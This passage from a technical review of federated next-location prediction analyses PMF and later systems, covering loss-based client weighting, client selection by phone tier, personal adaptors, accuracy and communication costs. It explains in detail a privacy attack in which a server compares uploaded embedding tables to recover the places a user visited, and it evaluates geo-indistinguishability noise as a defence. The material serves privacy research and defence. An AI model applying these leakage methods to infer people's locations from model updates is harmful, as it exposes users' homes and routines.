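Kundroo, Singh and Kim (2026) draw the opposite conclusion about high losses. In *FedLBW*, they weight each client by the inverse of its loss, because a high loss may indicate a poorly trained model. On one image-recognition benchmark with very uneven data, this raised accuracy by up to 7.6% over existing methods. *FedSCAM (Federated Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Clustered Aggregation and Modulation)* (2026) includes two other methods in its comparisons, FedLW and FedNoLoWe, which weight clients by loss to make the average more robust.

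FedLBW is hard to apply to PMF because FedLBW's server measures the losses on a small dataset it holds. For next-location prediction, that dataset would have to contain people's trajectories, which PMF is meant to keep off the server. PMF instead relies on the loss each phone reports, so a dishonest phone can gain weight by reporting a high one. If 399 phones report a loss of 3 and one reports 1,200, that phone receives about half the total weight.

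*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) tests a similar attack against a different weighting scheme. Malicious clients uploaded harmful updates and reported losses up to one standard deviation below the honest average. The server's weights also depended on how well each update agreed with the others, and the malicious clients' weights fell to almost zero within about 28 rounds. PMF's published algorithm has no such check, so it depends on clients being honest.

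### Which phones take part

PMF's polling is meant to be fairer than random selection because each available phone gets its turn. Feng and colleagues did not test this separately either. Whether it is fair in practice depends on which phones count as available. An operator that wants quick rounds may leave out slow phones, whose owners may move differently from other users.

In *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction* (2026), Zanella, Delgado de Santos and colleagues measured this effect using two weeks of network data from about 53,000 phones in a European capital. They sorted the phone models into three tiers by age, price and computing speed. Owners of low-tier phones travelled less widely and more often lived in deprived areas.

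The researchers then trained a simple recurrent network with federated averaging and measured how strongly its errors depended on phone tier. Leaving out the low-tier phones made this dependence 16% stronger, and taking equal numbers from each tier made it 34% weaker. Overall accuracy hardly changed, with a median error of 308 metres for the natural mix, 314 without low-tier phones and 313 with equal numbers. These were also simulations, and they combined three large groups of users instead of thousands of separate phones.

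PMF's weighting would not necessarily correct such an imbalance. In Zanella and colleagues' data, owners of high-tier phones had the most varied movements, which are usually harder to predict. The model's loss on their data would then tend to be higher, so weighting by loss would increase their influence. Weighting by record count would also increase it, since their trajectories averaged 155 points, against 99 for low-tier phones. Choosing equal numbers of clients from each tier addresses the imbalance directly, but the server has to know each client's phone model.

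### The personal adaptor

A shared network cannot fit everyone's habits equally well, so PMF adds a small vector for each user, the personal adaptor. It changes the hidden state just before the output stage. Feng and colleagues designed two versions, one that adds a personal bias bₚ and one that multiplies by a personal filter:

h′ = h + bₚ

h′ = h ∗ σ(vₚ)

Each version of the adaptor has as many numbers as the hidden state, 64 by default. The phone tunes these numbers after federated training, with every other parameter frozen, and never uploads them. The researchers kept the adaptor small because a larger one could overfit, or memorise, one person's few records.

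With the default output, the bias changes the score of location i to eᵢ · h + eᵢ · bₚ, so each location gains or loses a fixed amount, whatever the person has done that day. In the small example above, the station scored 0.6 and home scored −0.4. A bias of (−1, 0) lowers the station's score by 0.8 to −0.2 and raises home's by 0.5 to 0.1, which puts home ahead. The bias can capture that someone goes home unusually often, but because it acts through the shared embeddings, it also raises the scores of other places with embeddings similar to home's, including some that the person has never visited.

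The filter's effect depends on the current trajectory. Each entry of σ(vₚ) lies between 0 and 1, so the filter can weaken an entry of the hidden state but cannot strengthen it or change its sign. For example, if an entry mainly reflects the time of day, the filter can reduce its influence for someone who works irregular shifts.

The adaptor has a similar role to the vector of 16 numbers that DeepMove stores for each user. DeepMove trains these vectors together with the rest of the network, so the server holds everyone's, whereas the server in PMF holds no personal vectors.

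### Accuracy in simulation

Feng and colleagues tested PMF on ten months of Foursquare check-ins from 2,293 users in Tokyo, four months of located Twitter posts from 24,161 users in Los Angeles, and the dense Beijing app records described earlier. On the 500-metre grid, Los Angeles had 5,736 cells and Beijing 11,836, against Tokyo's 3,021. The table gives top-1 accuracy:

| Method | Where the records are during training | Tokyo | Los Angeles | Beijing |
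|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best personal model | Phone | 0.164 | 0.386 | 0.623 |
| Joint LSTM | Server | 0.217 | 0.497 | 0.718 |
| DeepMove | Server | 0.232 | 0.498 | 0.714 |
| Basic PMF | Phone | 0.209 | 0.489 | 0.694 |
| PMF with personal adaptor | Phone | 0.213 | 0.495 | 0.715 |

The joint LSTM is the fairest comparison because it is the same network trained on pooled data. Basic PMF scored 0.8 percentage points lower in Tokyo and Los Angeles and 2.4 lower in Beijing. The adaptor narrowed these gaps to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3 points. PMF with the adaptor still improved on the best personal model by 15% to 30%, so it kept most of the benefit of pooling while the records stayed on the phones.

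The adaptor helped most in Beijing, where it added 2.1 points, compared with 0.4 in Tokyo and 0.6 in Los Angeles. The dense Beijing records gave each phone much more data for tuning the 64 numbers. It is unclear from the published figures which version of the adaptor produced them.

Repeated stays make dense data easy to predict, so even a Markov model trained on all users' pooled records matched basic PMF's score of 0.694 in Beijing. PMF beat the Markov model there only with the adaptor. In Tokyo, basic PMF scored 0.209 and the Markov model 0.186.

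The results table in the PMF paper also does not show whether noise was used or, if it was, the value of the noise parameter ε. PMF uses noisy locations to train its embedding table, and a smaller ε moves them further from the true ones. In a separate test on the Tokyo data, top-1 accuracy was just over 0.20 at ε = 20 and about 0.15 at ε = 0.05. The 0.209 in the main table is therefore close to PMF's accuracy with weak noise and does not show its accuracy with strong protection.

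Ezequiel and colleagues wanted to compare their federated predictors with PMF but could not, because PMF was not publicly available. Their results were much worse than those reported for PMF. They trained the plain GRU network on a larger Foursquare dataset split between simulated clients, with ten epochs of local training in each of ten rounds. Top-1 accuracy was 25.0% when one client held all the data, 13.1% with two clients and 9.1% with four. Extending the four-client training to 200 rounds raised accuracy only to 11.3%.

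The two experiments differ in several ways that could affect their results. Ezequiel and colleagues predicted individual places instead of grid cells, and each of their clients held records from thousands of users. Their clients also trained for ten epochs between rounds of averaging, while PMF's trained for one, so their models had more time to diverge. Still, the contrast suggests that federated training keeps the loss of accuracy small only under some settings, such as PMF's.

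### Communication costs

Feng and colleagues put the model's size at about 10 megabytes and the number of rounds per phone at about ten, which gives roughly 100 megabytes of traffic per user. If the same LSTM were trained on a server, each phone would upload its user's records once, which are smaller than the model, and download the finished network once. Purely personal models need no communication.

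The 10-megabyte figure can only be an order-of-magnitude estimate. The default Tokyo network has about 230,000 parameters, or 0.9 megabytes at four bytes each. A network's size depends mainly on the number of locations. If a service kept Tokyo's original 67,124 places instead of merging them into cells, the location embedding table alone would need 17 megabytes.

More clients per round means fewer rounds but more uploads in total. To reach a top-1 accuracy of about 0.19 in Tokyo, the simulation needed the following:

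| Clients per round | Rounds | Total uploads | Average uploads per phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 6,000 | 2.6 |
| 400 | 34 | 13,600 | 5.9 |

Increasing the number of clients from 100 to 400 cut the number of rounds by 43% but more than doubled the traffic. Final accuracy also rose up to 400 clients, then fell slightly with 1,000. Feng and colleagues compare this to ordinary training, where a moderate batch of examples per step works better than a single example or the whole dataset.

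PMF argues that extra clients barely lengthen a round because the phones train at the same time. In practice, the server has to wait for the slowest phone or go on without it, and a very slow phone is more likely when there are more clients. Zanella and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which slow devices made training take up to 2.32 times as long and lowered accuracy by up to 9.2%. The PMF simulation did not include slow phones, flat batteries or lost connections. With 400 clients, the server also receives about six models from each phone instead of two or three, and an attacker who controls the server can compare each one with the global model the server sent out.

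## Federated predictors after PMF

PMF gives each person only 64 numbers of their own and averages the rest of the network over many phones. Later designs change what the phones send, how the server combines it, or how the network represents places, mostly because averaging works badly when people's movements differ.

### Why averaging can hurt

Suppose two people leave the same station every morning, one for an office and the other for a gym. Training on the first phone moves a parameter to 0.8, and training on the second moves it to −0.6. With equal weights, the server's average is 0.1, which suits neither person. This divergence between the phones' models is called client drift.

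Averaging also weakens predictions of rarely visited places. If only one of 400 phones has been to a mountain hut, training on that phone raises the hut's score, but training on the other 399 lowers it slightly, because the hut is a wrong answer for all of their records. Averaging the results removes most of the increase from the one phone.

A common remedy, FedProx, adds a penalty to each client's loss Lₖ for moving away from the global model wₜ:

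Lₖ(w) + (μ/2) · ‖w − wₜ‖²

A larger μ keeps the clients closer together, but they learn less from their own data. Zanella and colleagues tested FedProx on their simple recurrent network, which predicts coordinates. The median error was 274 metres with pooled data, 308 with federated averaging and 299 with FedProx. When each of their three groups held only phones from one price tier, so that the groups differed more, federated averaging's median error rose to 338 metres. The mean error, however, was 737 metres with both pooled data and ordinary federated averaging, because the federated model did slightly better on the hardest predictions.

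### A simple network and a stronger one

Ezequiel and colleagues asked whether existing predictors could go into federated training without a redesign. They started with a plain GRU network, DeepMove and Flashback, a recurrent network that looks back at its own earlier hidden states. DeepMove learns which past records matter, whereas Flashback uses a fixed formula:

weight = ½(1 + cos 2πΔT) · exp(−αΔT) · exp(−βΔD)

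Here ΔT is the time in days since the earlier record, and ΔD is the distance from it. With the recommended α of 0.1, the time part of the weight is zero for a record exactly twelve hours old, 0.90 for one exactly a day old and 0.50 for one exactly a week old.

DeepMove reached a top-1 accuracy of only 1.3% on pooled Foursquare check-ins, so the researchers dropped it. Their code did reproduce DeepMove's published results when they prepared the data as its inventors had, which suggests that the different preparation caused the failure. The other two networks went on to federated training, with these top-1 accuracies:

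| Training | GRU, Foursquare | Flashback, Foursquare | GRU, Gowalla | Flashback, Gowalla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 23.5% | 26.3% | 5.6% | 11.6% |
| Two clients | 13.1% | 5.6% | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| Four clients | 9.1% | 3.4% | 1.5% | 1.6% |

The simple GRU network lost less of its accuracy than Flashback on Foursquare, but it still lost over 60% with four clients. On the sparser Gowalla check-ins, Flashback was still more accurate with two clients, but neither was much use with four. Each upload of Flashback's 3.4 million parameters also takes about 14 megabytes, compared with 3 for the GRU network.

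Ezequiel and colleagues attribute much of the loss to differences between clients' data, although they assigned users to clients at random, so each client held a similar mix of thousands of people. Part of the loss may come from averaging the vector that both networks store for each user. Only the client holding that user's records trains the vector, so with four equally weighted clients, the average keeps about a quarter of each change.

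They also ran a test on the ten most active Foursquare users. A network trained only on these ten people had a top-5 accuracy of 33% with pooled data and 36% with federated training. Training on everyone gave 10% with pooled data and 1% with federated training. This comparison changes whose data the network learns from, so it cannot isolate the effect of differences between clients. The researchers ran no privacy attack and gave no formal privacy guarantee. They mention differential privacy only as a possible addition.

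### STSAN: a different mixture for each client

*Predicting Human Mobility with Federated Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) replaces the recurrent network with STSAN, which uses self-attention, the mechanism behind Transformers. STSAN has one attention layer for a person's geographic preferences and another for when they are active.

To handle different habits, STSAN uses adaptive model fusion, which gives each client a mixture of a local and a global model. In its simplest form, such a mixture is

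w = a · w_local + (1 − a) · w_global

With a = 0.5, the office-goer's parameter of 0.8 and the global 0.1 become 0.45, which keeps half of the office-goer's difference from the global value. As Belal and colleagues describe the method, STSAN learns this personalisation on the server at each aggregation step. The server therefore handles the personalised part as well, whereas PMF's personal adaptor never leaves the phone.

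In the comparison by Belal and colleagues, the federated model STSAN had a top-1 accuracy of 43.0% on New York check-ins and 39.1% on Tokyo check-ins. VANext, the best of the models trained on pooled data, scored 36.3% and 34.4%, and DeepMove scored 30.1% and 26.7%. These models are different networks from STSAN, so the results don't show that federated training improves accuracy. Measuring how much accuracy federated training loses would require a version of STSAN trained on pooled data.

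Belal and colleagues found that STSAN had not been compared with federated rivals, had no specific privacy measure and had not been assessed for communication overhead. Of the five federated trajectory predictors they reviewed, they credited only PMF with addressing privacy. Only STLPF (2022), another self-attention design, had been compared with a federated competitor. STLPF scored 40.7% in New York and 38.9% in Tokyo, close to STSAN. An earlier attention-based system by Fan et al. (2019) trained first on a smaller mobility dataset to reduce communication, but still needed more than 1,000 rounds.

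### FedGeo: adding the map

A phone learns how places relate only from its owner's trips. Park, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *FedGeo*, supply some of the missing knowledge from a map. Their method changes three steps on the server and works with different prediction networks:

1. Before sending out the model, the server blends each location's embedding with those of its neighbours.
2. It picks clients with a probability proportional to the entropy of their visits. Someone who divides their records evenly among eight cells has an entropy of 3 bits, and someone with two cells has 1 bit, so the server picks the first person three times as often.
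3. It averages the returned models, measures how similar each client's layers are to that average, and then averages again with more weight on the similar ones.

For a location i with nᵢ neighbours, the blending in step 1 is

eᵢ′ = (q · eᵢ + Σⱼ eⱼ) / (q + nᵢ)

where the sum runs over the neighbours. If one entry is 0.8 for the noodle shop's cell and 0.2 and 0.5 for two neighbours, then q = 2 gives (1.6 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.575. The neighbours' positions come from a map, so this step needs nobody's movement records.

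Park and colleagues tested FedGeo on the ten most active users in each of two datasets, with cells 100 metres wide. Mobile-T contains records from a mobile operator's base stations, and Geo-Life contains GPS traces. The best results came with CTLE, a Transformer-based predictor. The table shows top-1 accuracy:

| Method | Mobile-T | Geo-Life |
|---|---|---|
| CTLE, pooled data | 10.7% | 24.7% |
| CTLE with FedGeo | 10.0% | 13.6% |
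| CTLE with FedProx | 7.8% | 13.3% |
| CTLE with federated averaging | 5.6% | 8.5% |
| Adaptive model fusion | 7.8% | 8.0% |
| PMF | 4.1% | 6.2% |

On the operator's records, FedGeo was almost as accurate as pooled training, but on the GPS traces it was 45% less accurate. Its lead over other federated methods is uncertain because the researchers reported each method's best result on the test data, and FedGeo's accuracy on Mobile-T varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points over the last ten rounds. Only two of the ten clients took part in each of these rounds.

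The value of the map is also unclear. At the best setting, q = 10,000, three neighbours together contribute just 0.03% of an embedding per round, yet adding only the blending to federated averaging raised accuracy on Mobile-T from 5.6% to 8.2%. Adding only the entropy-based selection raised it from 5.6% to 9.2%. That selection favours people with varied movements, who more often owned expensive phones in Zanella and colleagues' data, so it could under-represent owners of cheaper phones.

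Park and colleagues do not report how much data the clients and server exchange, but the published sizes allow an estimate. Mobile-T has 79,812 cells, and the network stores 128 numbers per cell at its input and another 128 at its output. These two tables alone take about 82 megabytes per upload. The FedGeo paper promises to guarantee privacy, but it tests no attack and offers no formal guarantee. The server also needs a measure of how varied each person's movements are, and it sees each client's model separately because it compares each one with the average.

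### FGLP: relative positions

*FGLP* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) predicts where a pedestrian or cyclist will be one minute later. A phone could use the prediction to adjust video quality before its owner enters an area with poor 5G coverage.

The phone converts its GPS track into nine successive changes of position, such as "12 metres north, 5 metres east". It also counts how often its owner has been in each cell of a 200-metre square around them. A bidirectional LSTM processes the movements, and a convolutional network processes the visit counts. Their combined output selects one of 100 cells, each 20 metres wide, which the phone converts back into a physical location.

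FGLP places each person at the centre of their own square, so people in different districts train the same outputs. This avoids much of the conflict between updates from phones with data on different places. FGLP also has no location embedding table, whose updates could reveal which places a person visited.

Jiang and colleagues tested it on one day of movements from Open PFLOW, a Tokyo dataset with 617,040 users:

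| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pooled data | 95.5% |
| Federated, 320 users per round | 66.4% |
| Only the volunteers' data, on the server | 79.2% |
| Volunteers' data, then federated training | 84.2% |

A small group of volunteers, for example under 5% of users, agrees to share their records. The server trains on these records first, and each phone then mixes 100 of the volunteers' samples with its own. Training on the volunteers' pooled data worked better than ordinary federated training, and adding federated training brought another five percentage points. The volunteers lose privacy, since their data go to the server and to other users' phones.

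On pooled data, the convolutional network alone scored 50.1% and the LSTM alone 22.2%. Jiang and colleagues did not compare FGLP with other federated systems. FGLP did not match its high Tokyo score on Geolife (spelled Geo-Life in the FedGeo tests), where it reached 40.0% with pooled training, or 44.8% with pooled training that started on Tokyo.

In tests on Android phones, FGLP used less than 200 megabytes of memory. A Pixel 3XL made a prediction in 46 milliseconds and trained on 200 samples in 15 minutes. The researchers estimate that a full battery would last for 12.9 million predictions. At 46 milliseconds each, those predictions would take almost seven days of continuous computing, so the estimate looks far too optimistic.

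They acknowledge that gradients can leak locations if a model uses physical coordinates, and argue that using relative positions substantially reduces this risk. This is plausible because the same movements could have happened in many places, but they did not test it with an attack. The counts in the square still describe a person's routes, and the server registers each phone, so it can link each user's updates over time.

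### FLLL³M: products of embeddings and a language model

In FLLL³M, phones send processed location data instead of trained models. Soni, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Predict Your Next Move Without Breaking Your Privacy?*, describe the following procedure:

1. The phone turns each record into an embedding of 128 numbers and trains a small Transformer, which stays on the phone.
2. It multiplies every entry of one record's embedding by every entry of the next record's. The result, called an outer product, is a table of 128 × 128 numbers that represents one move.
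3. It adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every number and uploads the table.
4. The server averages the tables over all users. A small network converts the average into an input for a language model, whose own parameters stay fixed.

Without noise, the outer product would give away both embeddings almost completely. For embeddings (1, 2) and (3, 1), it is

| | 3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
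| **1** | 3 | 1 |
| **2** | 6 | 2 |

Each row is a multiple of (3, 1), and each column is a multiple of (1, 2). A server that knew the embeddings could look up which two places these vectors belong to, so the protection of an individual upload depends on the noise. Soni and colleagues describe the noise as local differential privacy, meaning that the phone adds it before sending anything, but they don't state an ε. Calculating one would require a limit on the size of the outer products, which they don't specify. They also didn't run an attack.

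One outer product has 16,384 numbers, or about 66 kilobytes at four bytes each. The average Tokyo user in the PMF data has 234 records and would upload about 15 megabytes to send every move once. The paper does not report how much data the system transmits. It reports 280 million parameters and 8.4 to 8.7 gigabytes of memory for the system, without dividing these between phone and server.

The accuracy figures for FLLL³M are unreliable because the paper reports them inconsistently. Top-1 accuracy on Brightkite, a set of check-ins, is 52.5% in the results table but 10.4% in the abstract. On Gowalla, it is 11.7% in the table and 12.6% in the abstract. Soni and colleagues write that removing the noise slightly improved accuracy, but in the table it fell from 11.7% to 10.7% on Gowalla. Even by the table's figures, the advantage over DeepMove is small, at 11.7% to 10.5% on Gowalla. They compared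 FLLL³M only with centralised predictors.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

Published accuracies reflect the task as much as the method:

| System and data | Possible answers | Pooled | Federated | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMF, Tokyo check-ins | 3,021 cells of 500 m | 21.7% | 21.3% | 2% |
| FGLP, Tokyo pedestrians | 100 cells of 20 m | 95.5% | 66.4% | 30% |
| FedGeo, Geo-Life | 50,008 cells of 100 m | 24.7% | 13.6% | 45% |
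| GRU, Foursquare, 200 rounds | about 69,000 places | 23.5% | 11.3% | 52% |

A random guess would be right once in 100 times in FGLP's task and once in 50,008 times in FedGeo's. FGLP also predicts only a minute ahead, while the next check-in may be days away. The relative loss is more informative because it compares a federated network with the same network trained on pooled data, but it still depends on the number of clients, the data per client and the training schedule.

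The studies also filter their data differently. Ezequiel and colleagues kept Foursquare users with at least 100 check-ins, Soni and colleagues required only 10, and Park and colleagues used the ten people with the most data. DeepMove's scores on Tokyo check-ins show how much such choices matter. It scored 23.2% in the PMF tests by Feng and colleagues, 26.7% in the comparison by Belal and colleagues, and 18.1% in the one by Lyu and colleagues. The "DeepMove" that Park and colleagues tested is an unrelated model of the same name.

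The comparison by Belal and colleagues mixes different tasks. It lists the GRU network's 11.3% under New York, but Ezequiel and colleagues tested that network on a Foursquare dataset with about 40 times as many check-ins as the New York one. It also compares PMF's 21.3% on grid cells with STSAN's 39.1%. Park and colleagues ran PMF and adaptive model fusion on the same data and found that fusion did better, but they used only ten people per dataset.

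Related systems that recommend places are no easier to compare. *Personalized Recommendation Models in Federated Settings* (2025) lists six, including FedPOIRec and CPF-POI. Five used Foursquare data, but of these only PrefFedPOI reported accuracy. The others used measures such as precision or ranking quality. Three of the six have no public code.

### Trials on real phones

Federated learning already runs on ordinary phones for other tasks, such as word suggestions in Google's keyboard. For next-location prediction, Park and colleagues ran a small trial in which they installed FedGeo on the phones of 17 consenting customers for two weeks. Its top-1 accuracy was 11.5%, compared with 20.2% for the same network trained centrally, and its top-5 accuracy was 26.3%, compared with 33.9%. The top-1 figure is 43% lower, although Park and colleagues saw no significant degradation.

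None of the studies described here reports a federated next-location predictor in regular public use. Jiang and colleagues measured speed and memory on real phones but simulated the users. Ezequiel and colleagues ran out of graphics memory with more than four simulated clients. Li and colleagues' survey of federated learning in human sensing considers such artificial divisions of people among clients a simplified set-up.

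Two studies from 2026 train across organisations or parts of a network instead of individual phones. Crivellari and Shi (2026), in *Federated LSTM-based deep learning model for privacy-preserving predictions of human trajectories*, combine several data providers and compare federated training with separate and pooled training. Zanella and colleagues chose three large groups because a mobile operator could organise its network that way. Training this way doesn't rely on each phone's battery and connection, but the organisations already hold trajectories from their users' phones, so federated training limits only what the organisations share with one another.

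## Reading visited places from an uploaded model, and PMF's protection

In every round, the PMF server has both the model it sent to each chosen phone and the model that phone sent back. Feng and colleagues describe a simple attack that needs little more than these two models. The attacker compares their location embedding tables row by row, and the rows that changed mark the places the phone's owner has visited. To counter the attack, PMF trains this table on noisy locations.

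### Comparing the two tables

The attack is easiest to follow in the version of PMF with a separate projection layer. In that version, the network uses the location embedding table only to look up its inputs, so training changes a row only if the phone looked up that location. Take an invented city with five cells and two numbers per row. The owner goes from home to the station, the office and the noodle shop:

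| Cell | Row sent to the phone | Row returned |
|---|---|---|
| Home | (−0.50, 0.20) | (−0.51, 0.23) |
| Station | (0.80, −0.40) | (0.78, −0.41) |
| Office | (0.20, 0.20) | (0.23, 0.19) |
| Noodle shop | (1.00, 1.00) | (1.00, 1.00) |
| Cinema | (−0.80, 0.20) | (−0.80, 0.20) |

The changed rows reveal home, the station and the office. The attack misses the noodle shop because it was the last place in the trajectory, so the network had to predict it but never looked up its row.

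PMF also uses weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and could in principle blur the comparison. At the published settings, each step shrinks the parameters by two parts in a hundred million, which is lost to rounding in the usual 32-bit numbers.

The average Tokyo user visited 29 places, so at most about 29 of the 3,021 rows would change. The server can match each row to its cell.

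*Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) had already described this leak for both words and locations. It also showed that an attacker can track changes over time, in one experiment detecting when a particular person started and stopped appearing in another participant's training photographs. If phones train on new records in each round, a server could similarly detect when the row for a clinic first changes.

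The comparison reveals a set of places without their order or times. For text, *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) calls this kind of leakage "shallow", because it is hard to rebuild a sentence from unordered words. An unordered set of locations is more harmful, because a person's home and workplace are often enough to single them out.

### Why every row moves in the default design

PMF's default output scores each cell j with that cell's own embedding, zⱼ = eⱼ · h, so the table also receives gradients from the output. Let y be the true next location and pⱼ the probability the model gives to cell j. The loss is

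L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Its slope with respect to each score is

∂L/∂zⱼ = pⱼ − 1[j = y]

where 1[j = y] is 1 for the true next location and 0 for every other cell. Changing eⱼ changes the score zⱼ in proportion to h, so the gradient for row j is

∂L/∂eⱼ = (pⱼ − 1[j = y]) h

A softmax gives every cell a non-zero probability, so every row has a non-zero gradient. An attacker who marked every changed row as visited would therefore mark the whole city.

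The direction of the change still separates the true location from the rest. A training step subtracts the gradient, so it moves the true location's row along h and every other row the opposite way. Suppose the hidden state after the office record is h = (1, 0.5), the owner goes on to the noodle shop, and the learning rate is PMF's 0.02:

| Cell | Score zⱼ | Probability pⱼ | pⱼ − 1[j = y] | Change in row, in thousandths |
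|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noodle shop | 1.5 | 0.51 | −0.49 | (+9.8, +4.9) |
| Station | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.21 | (−4.1, −2.1) |
| Office | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 | (−3.1, −1.5) |
| Home | −0.4 | 0.08 | 0.08 | (−1.5, −0.8) |
| Cinema | −0.7 | 0.06 | 0.06 | (−1.1, −0.6) |

The attacker can see that one row moved in the opposite direction from the other four without knowing h. The rows for home, the station and the office also change because the network looked them up as inputs, but the table omits these changes.

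A real update combines many predictions, each with its own hidden state hₜ. If the parameters change little during training, the output moves row j by roughly

η Σₜ (1[yₜ = j] − pₜⱼ) hₜ

The directions no longer align neatly, but the sizes still differ. A typical Tokyo cell has a probability of about 1/3,021, so its small contributions over 234 predictions add up to at most 0.08 times the length of a typical h, while a single real visit contributes almost the full length.

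Popular places are harder to classify. If the model gives a large station a probability of 5% in each of 234 predictions, the station's row can move by nearly 12 times the length of h, even if this person has never been there. The attacker can partly correct for this by checking which places the global model gives high probabilities. Feng and colleagues don't state the rule their attack used to decide which rows had changed enough.

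Google's keyboard app, Gboard, has a next-word predictor with almost the same design as PMF: an LSTM that uses one table of 9,502 words for both its input and its output. It also adds a bias, a single learned number, to each word's score. The gradient of that bias is

Σₜ (pₜⱼ − 1[yₜ = j])

Without h in the formula, the sign is positive for every word the user did not type and usually negative for a word the user typed. It can be positive for a common word that the user typed only once, because the word's probabilities in the other predictions may add up to more than 1.

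Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, extracted this network from the app and trained it on sets of 16 to 256 short sentences from text messages. Their attack recovered the typed words with high accuracy, except for words outside the app's vocabulary. The batch size and the number of passes through the data made little difference. PMF's projection layer has a similar bias for each cell, so the sign test would apply to it directly. The default output has no such bias, which makes the attack less direct but does not remove the leak.

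### Group optimisation

PMF could protect the table by training the whole network on noisy locations, but this lowers accuracy considerably. Group optimisation limits the noise to the part of the network that Feng and colleagues consider risky. Each chosen phone does the following:

1. It divides the model into a risky group, the location embedding table, and a normal group, which contains the time embeddings and the LSTM.
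2. It makes a noisy copy of its owner's records by moving every location a random distance in a random direction.
3. It holds the normal group fixed and trains the table on the noisy copy.
4. It holds the table fixed and trains the normal group on the true records.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for the set number of epochs, one by default, and uploads both groups.

With m_r for the risky group, m_n for the normal group, D for the true records and D_ε for the noisy copy, the two training steps are

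m_r ← m_r − α∇L(m; D_ε)

m_n ← m_n − α∇L(m; D)

If the noise moves the noodle shop record to the cinema's cell, training changes the table as if the owner had gone to the cinema. An attacker who compares the tables then recovers the noisy places. These include a true place only if the noise left a record in its original cell or moved another record into it.

This explanation follows the paper's pseudocode. The paper's prose reverses steps 3 and 4, and the order affects the privacy guarantee. If the phone trains the table first, and there is only one epoch, the table's update depends only on the model the server sent and on the noisy copy. If the phone trains the LSTM first, the LSTM has already learned from the true records, so the table's gradients depend on those records too.

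### How far the noise moves a location

The noise comes from *Geo-Indistinguishability* by Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), who wanted to let someone in Paris search for nearby restaurants without giving an exact position. Ordinary differential privacy is too strict for this, because it would make a position in Paris almost indistinguishable from one in London, and the results would be useless. Geo-indistinguishability instead lets the protection weaken as the distance between two positions grows.

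Let K be a random procedure that replaces a true location with a reported one. K is ε-geo-indistinguishable if, for any two true locations x and x′ and every set Z of possible reports,

Pr[K(x) ∈ Z] ≤ exp(ε · d(x, x′)) · Pr[K(x′) ∈ Z]

where d is the distance between them. With ε = 1 per kilometre, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 1.65 for places 500 metres apart, and of about 22,000 for places 10 kilometres apart. The report may therefore reveal the district, but it gives little help in choosing between neighbouring blocks.

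Andrés and colleagues achieve this with the planar Laplace mechanism. For a true location l, the probability density of reporting the point p is

D(l, p) = (ε² / 2π) · exp(−ε · d(l, p))

The density is highest at the true location, but there is more area further out, since a ring of radius r has a circumference of 2πr. Multiplying the two gives the density of the distance moved, ε² r exp(−εr). Its mean is 2/ε, and the chance of moving no further than r is

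1 − (1 + εr) exp(−εr)

To generate a noisy point, the phone draws a random direction and, separately, a random distance. Andrés and colleagues then move this point to the nearest point on a grid, and move any point outside the permitted area to the nearest one inside it. Feng and colleagues do not explain how PMF turns noisy points into cells.

They also give no unit for ε, which matters because, as Andrés and colleagues point out, ε = 0.1 per metre is the same as ε = 100 per kilometre. If PMF measures distance in kilometres, ε = 1 moves a location by 2 kilometres on average, and ε = 20 moves it by 100 metres, less than the width of a cell. At ε = 20, a location has a 96% chance of moving no more than 250 metres, so one near the middle of its cell usually stays there. At ε = 1, the chance of moving so little is under 3%.

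A mechanism can satisfy the definition with any ε, so satisfying it does not by itself guarantee much privacy. *Is Geo-Indistinguishability What You Are Looking for?* (2017) measured how often an attacker could identify the true location from a report, and found settings at which the formal guarantee ensured an attacker error rate of only about 1%. The actual error rate with Laplace noise was about 10%, so the attacker still identified the right place roughly nine times out of ten.

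### Attack risk and accuracy

Feng and colleagues ran their table comparison against PMF at different noise levels. They define attack risk as the share of the places a user truly visited that the attack recovers. The displacements in this table assume that ε is per kilometre:

| ε | Mean displacement | Tokyo | Los Angeles | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 0.987 | 0.779 | 0.606 |
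| 50 | 40 m | 0.972 | 0.708 | 0.583 |
| 20 | 100 m | 0.953 | 0.663 | 0.549 |
| 10 | 200 m | 0.849 | 0.560 | 0.471 |
| 5 | 400 m | 0.685 | 0.447 | 0.377 |
| 1 | 2 km | 0.411 | 0.334 | 0.256 |
| 0.5 | 4 km | 0.395 | 0.324 | 0.234 |
| 0.1 | 20 km | 0.381 | 0.320 | 0.222 |

Without noise, the attack recovered nearly every place in Tokyo but only 61% in Beijing. The paper does not explain the difference. Most of the fall in risk comes between ε = 20 and ε = 1. If the unit is the kilometre, the mean displacement grows over that range from a fifth of a cell's width to four times its width. The fall in risk is consistent with that unit but doesn't prove it.

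PMF's top-1 accuracy in Tokyo was still about 0.15 at ε = 0.05. When Feng and colleagues trained the whole network on noisy locations instead, accuracy fell from more than 0.20 at ε = 20 to below 0.09 at ε = 0.05. When the Tokyo risk was reduced to 0.4 for both methods, PMF lost less than five percentage points of accuracy, while the fully noisy network's accuracy fell to about 0.08.

PMF compares less favourably with models that stay on the phone. The best personal model in Tokyo reached 0.164 without uploading anything, while PMF reached 0.15 at ε = 0.05. At that noise level, an average user would have gained nothing from joining the federated training.

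In Los Angeles, accuracy hardly changed at any noise level. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the Twitter data, which is so sparse and repetitive that the LSTM can learn moves between a few isolated places without a good embedding table. Much of what the model learns about people's movements must therefore be in the LSTM, which trains on the true records.

### What the risk figure leaves out

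Attack risk measures recall, the share of a user's visited places that an attack finds. It ignores places the attack marks wrongly, so an attack that marks all 3,021 Tokyo cells would get the maximum score of 1, even though the average user had visited at most about 1% of them. A full evaluation also needs precision, the share of marked places that are correct.

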